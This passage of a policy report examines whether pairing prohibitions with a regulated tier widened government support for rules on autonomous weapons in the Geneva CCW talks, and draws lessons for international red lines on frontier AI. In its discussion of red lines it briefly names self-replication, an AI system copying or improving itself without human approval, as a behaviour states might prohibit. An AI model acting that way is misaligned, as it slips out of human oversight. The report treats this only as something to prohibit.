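# Whether pairing AI prohibitions with a regulated tier widens state support

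## What are a full ban, a two-tier approach and an AI red line?

Autonomous weapons are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Governments have discussed rules for them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Some states want a treaty that bans them altogether, and others see no need for new law. Many governments that would not accept a full ban have come to support a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

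Advocates of international limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face a similar choice. They can ask states for prohibitions alone, or for prohibitions paired with duties such as licensing and safety testing. The Geneva talks provide more than a decade of evidence on how governments respond to such a pairing.

### Autonomous weapons

Few governments want to prohibit the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, the radar-guided 20-millimetre gun first went to sea in 1980. It detects, evaluates, tracks and fires on an anti-ship missile by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

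The case for tolerating such a weapon rests largely on its targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, sets out the reasoning in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A missile, tank or warship is military by nature, so it is unlikely to be a protected civilian object at the moment of the strike. A bus, however, may carry soldiers for a while and be back in purely civilian use by the time the weapon fires.

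Weapons that select people as targets meet far more opposition. An example would be a drone that patrols an area and fires at any human shape its sensors detect. The ICRC wants all such weapons prohibited because it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The drone would have to distinguish civilians from fighters and recognise fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

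In September 2026 the states in the Geneva talks agreed on a description based on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On a plain reading, it covers the current Phalanx as well as the drone, because the Phalanx can also engage small boats, aircraft and helicopters, which may have people on board. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that the wording leaves key questions open, including whether a sensor becomes part of a weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack.

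### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself contains only general provisions, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any party may propose a further protocol, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly hoped for a sixth. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, most recently in November 2026.

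Informal meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which first met in 2017. The GGE is open to every party, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can attend. It negotiates text and reports to the parties, but it cannot make law.

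In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That phrase left open whether the result would be a treaty or guidance, so governments that opposed a treaty and governments that demanded one could work on the same text. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a working draft called the rolling text, which the group revised from 2024 to 2026. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted the non-binding set of elements.

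It did so by consensus, as its mandate required. InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, defines consensus as a decision made without a vote, to which no party formally and explicitly objects. A government that dislikes a text can therefore let it pass by staying silent or block it by formally objecting.

Russia has used that veto repeatedly. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes two cases in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. In 2021 the GGE could not adopt a substantive report, largely because Russia, India and Cuba opposed most of the draft, so the chair had to issue the draft as a personal summary. In 2022 the group adopted a report, but only after delegations had cut most of the substance. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on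 AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate" at the November 2026 review conference. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

A majority has no formal power under this rule. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 of the CCW's parties supported opening treaty negotiations by September 2026. That was more than half of the parties, but not enough to open negotiations.

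The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows how much the decision rule matters. It failed at a conference that required consensus because Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. A few days later the UN General Assembly, which can vote, adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts.

### Bans, tiers, red lines and licences

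A full ban would prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. The CCW already bans another class of weapon this way. Its Protocol IV of 1995 prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and states agreed to it before anyone had used one. A full ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to draft. Under a definition as broad as the one of September 2026, it would prohibit Phalanx on warships as well as drones that hunt people, unless the drafters added an exception.

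A two-tier approach avoids that result. Its prohibited tier lists what nobody may do, and its regulated tier permits everything else subject to conditions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December contains both. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as required by international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of law that limits how wars are fought. For weapons that pass that test, the draft provides that states "should" take measures such as limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of engagements, and making sure they can deactivate the weapon in time. A navy could keep Phalanx under those conditions.

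The term "two-tier approach" describes a structure but not its content. Boulanin found that by 2022 most states could accept a two-tier approach as one possible way forward, and that even the United States, which preferred voluntary good practices, acknowledged that the two were not necessarily incompatible. But states disagreed about what belonged in each tier and whether the result should be binding. A state that wanted a treaty against weapons that target people and a state that wanted a non-binding summary of existing law could both say they favoured two tiers.

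An AI red line is a specific AI use, behaviour or capability that states would agree to prohibit everywhere. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines on uses, which restrict what people do with AI, from red lines on behaviours, which restrict how systems are designed. A red line on uses could, for instance, prohibit anyone from using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even if a system is capable of it. The article's example of a prohibited behaviour is self-replication, in which an AI system copies or improves itself without human approval. Self-replication is easier to define and test for than a vaguer behaviour such as "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions.

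Licensing means that an activity may go ahead only after a public authority approves it. For example, a nuclear plant may run only after its operator shows that a serious failure is extremely unlikely. A licensing rule for frontier AI might require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model above some level of capability.

A red line forbids and a licence permits on conditions, but in practice the two may be hard to separate. The same article argues that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a behavioural red line. Somebody has to judge whether that proof is good enough, which is much of what a licensing authority does. For AI, then, part of the regulated tier might help enforce the prohibitions as well as win over reluctant governments.

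### Three kinds of state support

Reports on the Geneva talks often give the number of states that "support" new rules, but "support" can mean any of three acts, which commit a government to very different degrees.

The least demanding form of support is a vote for a General Assembly resolution. The Assembly's disarmament committee can decide by vote, as UNODA (2026) notes, so no single state can block a text there. But the resolutions are recommendations that do not bind member states, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains. A government can vote for a resolution that urges a treaty and later decline to join that treaty.

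Joining consensus on a non-binding text is a separate act, which shows that a government can accept the wording, at least as it interprets it. According to the United Nations transcript of the GGE meeting on 4 September 2026, Türkiye was ready to join consensus on the set of elements, on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It read the word "must" as referring only to obligations that each state already had. It also repeated its position that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

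Other governments joined the same consensus for other reasons. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia welcomed the report and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and called for treaty negotiations based on it. Counting the states that joined the consensus would group Türkiye, Russia and Austria together despite these differences.

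Agreeing to be bound by a treaty is the most demanding of the three. A government ratifies or accedes to the treaty, often after its parliament approves, and then owes legal duties to the other parties. No international vote can do this for a state, so the UN General Assembly has had to call on CCW parties to "express their consent to be bound" by protocols that already exist. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* shows that of 128 parties in March 2025, 111 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 the protocol on explosive remnants of war. No state has done this for autonomous weapons, because there is no treaty to join. The 70 parties that supported negotiations had not promised to accept the result.

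### Five forms of dilution

Dilution means weakening a prohibition. It can happen in five ways, and the invented examples below apply each one to the same starting rule: "It is prohibited to develop or use autonomous weapons that target people."

| Form of dilution | The rule afterwards |
|---|---|
| Narrowing the scope | "It is prohibited to use autonomous weapons that target people." (Development is now allowed.) |
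| Softening the verb | "States should avoid developing or using autonomous weapons that target people." |
| Adding an exception | "It is prohibited to develop or use autonomous weapons that target people, except to defend military bases." |
| Restating existing law | "It is prohibited to use autonomous weapons to attack civilians." |
| Moving the item to the regulated tier | "Autonomous weapons may target people if a commander has approved the area and duration of the attack." |

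A softer verb is the easiest change to spot, while a restatement of existing law is harder to notice because the wording stays firm. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians, so a government that accepts the fourth rule in the table takes on no new obligation. The ICRC proposed additions to the GGE's draft in August 2026 partly so that the text would not merely restate IHL. Some governments see value in restatement, since it can clarify how old rules apply to a new weapon. Restatement counts as dilution only where an earlier version went further than existing law.

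Exceptions also need to be judged individually. The rolling text of December 2025 would have let states keep a minimum number of unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. This exception would weaken a ban much less than one for defending bases, which would let armies put the weapons into service.

Whether a two-tier text looks diluted also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a full ban, every two-tier text is diluted by definition, because it regulates some weapons that the ban would prohibit. It is more useful to compare the prohibited tier that supporters first proposed with the one that remained after negotiation.

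### The question in two halves

Does a regulated tier bring in more states? And does it weaken the prohibitions?

The two questions have to be asked together, because support can rise for several reasons. Governments may join because regulation lets them keep weapons they consider legitimate, such as ship defences. They may also join because the prohibitions have been narrowed until they forbid nothing that anyone planned to do, or because the text is not binding. Only the first reason would show that the two-tier structure itself had increased support. Türkiye's statement fits the third, since its delegation would join only if the text created no new legal obligations.

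## What did different governments put in the two tiers?

Between 2021 and 2023, the ICRC and several groups of governments proposed two-tier rules for autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about which weapons to prohibit. The ICRC wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, among others. France and Germany focused on weapons that humans no longer control, and a group that included the United States focused on weapons that international humanitarian law already outlaws. Governments that wanted a treaty combined these criteria in different ways.

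### Banning weapons that target people

Since 2015, the ICRC (2021) had asked governments to limit autonomous weapons, but it had left open whether the limits should be law. In May 2021 it called for binding rules, including two prohibitions.

One prohibition covers weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as a weapon whose machine-learning software keeps changing its targeting criteria after launch. In the ICRC's view, IHL already outlaws such weapons as indiscriminate, and a treaty would help settle which weapons those are. The other prohibition covers any autonomous weapon designed or used to apply force against people. This would be new law because IHL has no general rule against these weapons, although the ICRC cites the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a precedent.

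Under the ICRC's proposal, all other autonomous weapons would face binding limits. The limits could restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature, cap the duration, area and number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require a supervisor who can switch them off. The ICRC based these limits on existing military practice. Armed forces already used autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles, protect tanks and attack radars, mostly for short periods and under supervision.

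### Banning weapons outside human control

France and Germany proposed a different prohibition in their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), under which states would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside human command and control.

That is a small category. France (2024) later sent the UN Secretary-General a text, written with Germany and five other European states, that describes these weapons as able to set their own objectives or change their mission without human approval. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, noted that France was restricting the term to weapons that did not yet exist. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, criticised the restriction to "lethal" weapons, because non-lethal ones can also cause great suffering.

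In 2022, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined France and Germany in urging the GGE to seek consensus on a "two-tier approach" (Finland et al., 2022). They justified the prohibition by arguing that weapons that cannot comply with IHL are already "de facto prohibited", and that weapons completely outside human control are therefore unlawful. On that reasoning, the prohibited tier mostly confirms existing law.

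The regulated tier is more demanding. States would review each weapon's legality, test and certify it, limit its missions in space and time, and keep "appropriate human control" throughout its life. Some of these requirements may be new, since Brazil, Chile and Mexico pointed out that meaningful human control is not a concept in existing law (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The Franco-German approach may therefore add more through its regulations than its prohibitions.

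The 2021 outline relied on measures each state would take at home, and the 2022 paper left the legal form open. By 2024 France supported a new CCW protocol that would make the same two tiers binding on the states that joined it.

### Banning what IHL already bans

In March 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a mixture of existing international humanitarian law and non-binding good practices, according to *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute. A year later the same six governments submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), subtitled "prohibitions and other regulatory measures".

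Under these articles, nobody may design an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, to cause excessive civilian harm every time it is used, or to carry out attacks that its commanders and operators would not be responsible for. Developers must also make sure users can anticipate and control the weapon's effects as IHL requires.

The remaining articles regulate use. Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, and the weapon must be reliable enough to hit them. Planners need to assess precautions such as warning civilians or attacking at a different time. States should train their personnel and investigate possible violations.

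The final article provides that the text does not create any legal obligation. Within a year, the six governments had moved from proposing "good practices" to proposing "prohibitions", but they had not offered to accept any new duties.

### Combining the tests in a treaty

Eleven governments, mostly Latin American but including the Philippines, Nigeria and Kazakhstan, proposed a binding protocol, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). It prohibits a weapon if its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and its use violates IHL principles or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the "and" means that a weapon outside human control stays lawful if its use meets the other standards, which the sponsors may not have intended.

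Their draft also lacks an express ban on targeting people. In 2021, eight of the eleven sponsors had asked for such a ban as members of an informal group of ten, whose demands Human Rights Watch recorded.

The State of Palestine (2023) stayed closer to the ICRC's position. It proposed to ban weapons that target people and those that cannot be used with meaningful human control. For a weapon to meet the control requirement, it must be predictable, reliable and explainable, and responsibility for its actions must be traceable to a human. The proposal also treats a weapon as autonomous if its operator merely clicks to accept each target without considering it.

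Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) has no separate ban on targeting people, but its regulated tier limits targets to objects that are military by nature. Because people are not objects, this condition would exclude anti-personnel weapons as effectively as a ban.

| Proposal | Prohibited | Regulated | New law or restatement? |
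|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Unpredictable weapons; weapons that target people | All others: limits on targets, time, area and setting; human supervision | New binding law, which goes beyond IHL on targeting people |
| France and Germany, with partners from 2022 | Lethal weapons completely outside human control and command | Other lethal autonomous weapons: legal review, testing, mission limits, human control | Prohibition restates IHL; control duties may add to it; legal form open until France backed a protocol |
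| US-led group, 2023 | Weapons designed to attack civilians, always cause excessive harm or escape human responsibility | Development and use: testing, reliability, precautions, training | Restatement, with no new obligation |
| Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | Weapons outside meaningful human control that also violate IHL or public conscience | Human control, registers, safeguards against bias, annual reports | New treaty, though its prohibition stays close to IHL |
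| State of Palestine, 2023 | Weapons that target people; weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control | Limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes; supervision | New treaty that goes beyond IHL |
| Pakistan, 2023 | Weapons without human control over the decision to use force; weapons that breach IHL or have unpredictable effects | Military objects only, no civilians present, interruptible at every stage | New treaty that goes beyond IHL |

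### One munition under each version

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army sends one over a front line for an hour. The software attacks any human figure carrying a rifle-shaped object, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The commander chose the area and the time, and can call the munition back.

The ICRC's version would prohibit this munition, however well it worked, because it applies force against people. The State of Palestine's treaty would do the same. The munition would not meet two requirements of Pakistan's proposal, because no human controls the decision to use force and the target is not an object.

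Draft Protocol VI is unclear on this point. Its definition of meaningful human control includes the ability to abort an operation, so the commander's power to recall the munition might satisfy it. Even if it did not, critics would still have to show that the munition breaches IHL or public conscience, perhaps because it cannot recognise a surrendering soldier.

The munition would probably fall in the regulated tier under the Franco-German papers of 2021 and 2022. A commander assigned its mission, so it is not completely outside human control, and neither paper excludes people as a type of target. The army would have to test the munition, limit its mission and leave "critical decisions over the use of force" to humans. Read strictly, that phrase would require someone to approve each strike, though the decision to launch would satisfy a looser reading. The 2024 version could prohibit the munition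 because it also bans weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, active fighters, and wounded or surrendering fighters.

The US-led articles would allow a commander to use the munition if only enemy soldiers occupied the trenches below and tests showed that it hit them reliably. It would probably fail the rule of distinction over a town where farmers carry tools and police carry rifles. The articles also provide that commanders "may need to consider" an autonomous weapon where it would reduce the danger to civilians. A general who expected the munition to do less damage than artillery could cite that clause to justify using it.

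### The dispute over targeting people

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons make a legal argument and a moral one. The legal argument is that whether a person may be attacked depends on their conduct, which can change between launch and strike. For example, a civilian may stop taking part in the fighting. The ICRC doubts that anyone can turn such judgements into a standard sensor profile.

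The State of Palestine adds that profiles built from body shape, skin colour or gait would reproduce bias. For example, a system might treat every man of military age as a fighter. It also rejects the suggestion that armies could confine these weapons to areas without civilians, because medics and wounded soldiers would still be there and civilians would bear the burden of staying away.

The moral argument is that a machine should not decide who dies. On this view, reducing a person to sensor data violates human dignity even when the person is a lawful target.

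Governments that resist the ban have mostly left it out of their drafts without arguing against it at length. Under the US-led articles, whether a combatant may lawfully rely on an autonomous function can depend on how well it performs, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. This implies an objection to banning the whole class, since a ban would rule out a weapon even where it made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

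The ICRC answers that the relevant comparison is between a person who chooses a specific target and a person who launches a weapon without knowing what it will strike, not between machines and humans. This helps explain why autonomous weapons create extra uncertainty. But if trials showed that a particular autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, a government could reasonably ask why the method of choosing targets should outweigh the result. Better recognition software could also weaken the claim about sensor profiles, since that claim is partly about technology.

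Better software would not weaken the moral argument, but that argument is hard to limit to weapons that target people, because an autonomous missile that hits a crewed tank also kills people no one selected. The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and calls them most acute where people are the target. It therefore also relies on the legal argument to distinguish soldiers from crewed tanks, since a tank remains a military object while a soldier's status can change.

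In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapon in use, apart from mines. A ban would have taken little from existing arsenals, but it would have ruled out an option that some armies could adopt cheaply. Remote-controlled sentry guns could already select human targets and needed an operator only to authorise fire, a step that a software upgrade could remove.

Even among governments that favoured regulation, whether to ban weapons that target people remained unsettled. *Laws for LAWS*, published by the German political foundation FES, reported broad agreement on prohibiting weapons that do not allow human control and regulating the rest. It listed a ban on targeting people only as something for committed states to examine. The British campaign group Article 36 (2025) named weak treatment of anti-personnel systems as one of two major gaps in the rolling text.

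### Why governments that refused a ban accepted two tiers

France has explained its reasons most fully. In its 2024 submission, it argued that armed forces will introduce autonomy gradually and for many purposes, from holding a drone's altitude to selecting targets. It expects benefits such as better protection for soldiers and less collateral damage, and does not want rules to hamper development unduly. With two tiers, France can renounce weapons beyond human control and keep developing the rest.

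The same structure lets states keep existing defences. The text attached to France's submission excludes merely "automated" systems, which might include a ship's gun that follows fixed rules. If the gun counted as autonomous instead, it would fall in the regulated tier because its crew sets its task, and the navy would still keep it.

Two tiers also make the definition less important. Under a full ban, the definition alone decides what is illegal, so a government has a strong reason to contest its wording. The governments do not put it quite this way, but their drafting reflects it. The US-led group used a definition broad enough to include Phalanx, which was safe because meeting the definition does not make a weapon unlawful. The Franco-German approach shifts part of the argument to the boundary between weapons "completely" outside human control and all others.

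A government that believes it complies with international humanitarian law can accept prohibitions drawn from it without changing its plans. Damien Cottier, a Swiss rapporteur for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, for example, presented two tiers as an intermediate solution between an outright ban and no regulation. The ban in his proposal consisted of recognizing that international law already prohibits fully autonomous lethal weapons.

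Support on these terms does not always extend to a treaty. Australia co-sponsored the US-led articles in 2023. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that it did not currently support negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to a summary by Stop Killer Robots (2024), the international coalition campaigning for a treaty. France was also flexible about legal form. Reaching Critical Will (2022), which monitors disarmament talks, reported that France backed the US-led paper of 2022 hoping for a code of conduct that year. The Philippines, a sponsor of the draft protocol, replied that there was no consensus on the US-led group's vision.

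Campaigners object that prohibitions of this kind forbid only what is already unlawful. Human Rights Watch argued that existing IHL was written on the assumption that humans would apply force, and therefore does not fully address the loss of human judgement or the risk of algorithmic bias. When Portugal suggested a non-binding compendium of existing law in 2021, several opponents of a treaty welcomed the idea. Austria responded that academics and civil society had already done that work, and the Philippines called the proposal a distraction.

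The objection is correct about the US-led articles, whose sponsors say they create no new obligations. Even so, an agreed list of tests and precautions would give critics a standard to cite. But each government would judge its own compliance. Pakistan raised this problem in 2023, when it called national weapons reviews useful but insufficient because other states cannot verify them.

### How the campaigners' demand changed

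Campaigners began by asking for a ban. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) recounts that in 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons". They meant robots that select targets and use force with no human input or only limited supervision. The two organisations treated ship defences and sentry guns as signs of what might follow. Autonomous weapons of the time had caused little public concern.

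By December 2021, Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data. The treaty would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons, subject to obligations that keep them under meaningful human control.

This was only partly a retreat. Campaigners kept their old demand in the prohibition on weapons without meaningful human control, and the ban on targeting people was a separate rule. But they now openly accepted that some weapons that choose their own targets could stay in service. The wider scope made some such concession hard to avoid, because banning everything within it would have banned missile defences.

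The ICRC's position of May 2021 also combined prohibitions with other regulations. Article 36 welcomed this combination and the call for new law in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. By October 2023, Stop Killer Robots (2023) was describing the best solution as a binding instrument that combined prohibitions and regulations.

Governments and campaigners had thus moved towards each other, which makes it harder to explain how two tiers won support. The campaign's demand in 2023 differed from its demand in 2012, so a government that rejected the first and endorsed the second did not necessarily change its mind about a ban.

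Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments in August to strengthen the GGE's draft elements, resist any cuts and support the draft as a basis for negotiations. The draft contained no ban on weapons that target people.

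## Did more states support rules once regulation was added to prohibition?

More governments support binding rules on autonomous weapons now than in 2020, but adding a regulated tier explains only part of the growth. It probably helped bring in a group of mostly European governments that had not backed a treaty before. It did not persuade the United States, Russia, India or Israel. Much of the remaining growth comes from changes in what campaigners count, governments that took a position for the first time, and resolutions that commit their supporters to very little.

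### From 30 states to 130

Campaigners' figures appear to show support rising from 30 states to 130 in six years. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) surveyed the public positions of 97 countries and found that 30 had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, although one of them, China, wanted to ban only their use. The figure of 130 comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Automated Decision Research counts every state that has expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since its monitoring began.

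A government could be among the 130 without having changed its position. South Africa, for example, had called since April 2018 for a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, but was not one of the 30 because it had not asked for a ban. When it announced the survey, Human Rights Watch (2020) said that the vast majority of the 97 countries considered human control critical, and that most of these already wanted a new treaty to retain it. So well over 30 countries supported a treaty in 2020.

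Support was higher still if group statements count. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 125 member states, had called several times since 2018 for a binding instrument with "prohibitions and regulations". Human Rights Watch reported these statements but did not attribute them to each member. If it had, its 2020 total would have been close to today's 130. The movement's wording also shows that many governments were asking for two tiers, at least collectively, before most of the apparent growth in support.

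At least some of the 30 states wanted a ban that was compatible with two tiers. Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons, which it wanted banned, as weapons that lack meaningful human control. This is close to what campaigners later placed in the prohibited tier. Austria called for a ban of this kind in April 2018. Six years later it wanted a treaty that would prohibit some weapons and keep the rest under meaningful human control, which added a demand to its earlier position and gave up little of it.

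| Date | Count | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 30 states | Had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| August 2024 | 47 of 58 submissions | Supported some form of prohibitions, regulations or both |
| August 2024 | 35 of 58 submissions | Clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument |
| September 2025 | 42 states | Were ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the rolling text |
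| End of 2025 | 46 states | The same |
| September 2026 | 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties | The same |
| September 2026 | 130 states | Had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument |

The 2024 figures come from replies to the UN Secretary-General's request for governments' views. The 47 submissions counted in Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) include any that favoured only prohibitions or only regulations, so the number does not measure support for a two-tier approach. Only 49 of the 58 submissions came from individual states. The rest came from bodies such as the European Union and the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), whose members could also reply separately.

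At least 12 of the 58 submissions supported limits of some kind without clearly supporting treaty negotiations. Only 12 of the 58 mentioned the need to prohibit weapons that target people.

Readiness to negotiate on a particular text is a more demanding measure than general support. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them by the end of the year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Another 26 states joined in March 2026 and four more in September, bringing the total to 76.

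Automated Decision Research points out that some of the 76 states have not explicitly supported a legal instrument. They endorsed versions of the text under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final week of negotiation. Some of the growth also came through a statement by the African Group, which can add many governments at once.

After that final week, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an even larger number, quoting the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that "128 states have reached consensus". That is the number of parties to the CCW, including those that stayed silent. By the morning of the last day, only 53 states had spoken for themselves in the session's formal meetings.

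### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has considered the subject every year since. States vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
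| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was one fewer than in 2023. Support in these votes was very high from the start and has not grown.

The small changes from year to year mean little, because attendance varies. In 2023 the same resolution received 12 fewer votes in the full Assembly than in the committee, and in 2025 it received eight more. In each of the six votes in the table, between 90 and 93 per cent of the states that voted or abstained were in favour.

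The resolutions won these majorities easily because they required little of states. In 2023 the Assembly stressed the urgency of the issue and asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Egypt, which in 2014 had called for a ban covering research, possession and use, voted in favour. So did the United States, which in 2019 had called treaty negotiations premature. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of which rules either would accept.

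Later resolutions went somewhat further. The one adopted in 2024 set up consultations in New York, and the 2025 General Assembly resolution called on the GGE to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. That resolution's preamble also mentions the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument "in line with a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations", but a government can vote for the resolution without endorsing his proposal.

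Sponsorship is a slightly better sign of commitment, since a sponsor puts its name to a text before the vote. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in a German journal on military ethics, lists the sponsors of the 2023 resolution. They include Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland, none of which had backed treaty negotiations by 2020, but the resolution they sponsored only requested views.

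### Which governments moved

The 42 states that Brazil spoke for in September 2025 offer a better test, because Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) names them all. Comparing that list with Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey shows each government's earlier position.

| Position in August 2020 | Number of the 42 |
|---|---|
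| Had called for a ban | 13 |
| Had called for binding rules, or was interested in them, without calling for a ban | 3 |
| Had discussed autonomous weapons without backing treaty negotiations | 18 |
| Did not appear in the survey | 8 |

The 18 states are the most likely to have moved to supporting rules once regulation was added. Sixteen are European, and the other two are New Zealand and Thailand. Some had not rejected a ban outright; Slovenia and Thailand, for example, had not commented on one. For others, dated statements document a change in position.

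| Government | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| France | April 2019: defence minister rejected calls for a ban | 2022: urged two tiers; 2024: backed a binding protocol; 2025: ready to negotiate |
| Germany | By 2020: proposed a non-binding declaration with France and did not support treaty negotiations | 2022: urged two tiers; 2025: ready to negotiate |
| Norway | August 2018: undecided whether a new instrument was needed | 2022: urged two tiers; 2025: ready to negotiate |
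| New Zealand | May 2019: said international law already set limits and planned to rely on it | 2025: ready to negotiate |
| Bulgaria | By 2020: had not supported proposals for a treaty | 2024: backed a two-tier protocol; 2025: ready to negotiate |

Spain, Sweden and Finland followed much the same path as Norway. The Netherlands had dismissed a ban as "inexpedient and unfeasible" but joined the call for two tiers in 2022. It is not among the 42, perhaps because its ambassador was chairing the talks. The Philippines, which had not supported a ban by 2020, moved earlier than most and co-sponsored a binding protocol with both tiers in 2022.

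Adding a regulated tier does not seem to have driven away the governments that wanted a ban. Thirteen of the original 30 governments were among the 42. In their 2024 submissions, Brazil, Costa Rica and Cuba asked for regulations alongside prohibitions. Cuba, which had promoted a ban since 2014, proposed prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating semi-autonomous ones, including drones.

China is harder to classify. In 2024 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and concluding a legal instrument on "acceptable" ones, which is a two-tier structure. But it warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence, and it did not join the 42 states.

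### Which governments did not move

The United States, Russia and Israel have opposed treaty negotiations throughout. Before 2020, Israel argued that autonomous weapons might comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. *Solutions*, a page on a website that campaigns for a treaty, also names India as a main opponent. In November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

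Several American allies did not change their positions either. Australia called a ban premature in 2018 and still opposed treaty negotiations in 2024. South Korea called a binding instrument "premature" in 2018. Canada wrote in 2024 that it was unclear what gaps a new treaty would fill. The United Kingdom said in 2013 that existing law was sufficient, and Article 36 criticised the UK for not joining the Brazilian statement even though it had repeatedly said it preferred to negotiate in the CCW.

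These four governments, along with Japan and the United States, had sponsored the non-binding US-led articles of 2023. None of the six is among the 42. They could accept a two-tier text, but not the prospect of a treaty based on such a text.

In 2016 Türkiye said it hesitated to support a general prohibition on weapons that were still hypothetical. A two-tier approach would meet much of that objection, but in September 2026 Türkiye still opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

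### What else could explain the growth?

One alternative explanation is that the ICRC influenced states by endorsing binding two-tier rules in May 2021. The timing is consistent with this, since seven European governments urged the GGE to adopt a two-tier approach the following year. But the ICRC endorsed the same structure whose effect is in question, so timing alone cannot show whether states were persuaded by the ICRC's authority or by the structure itself.

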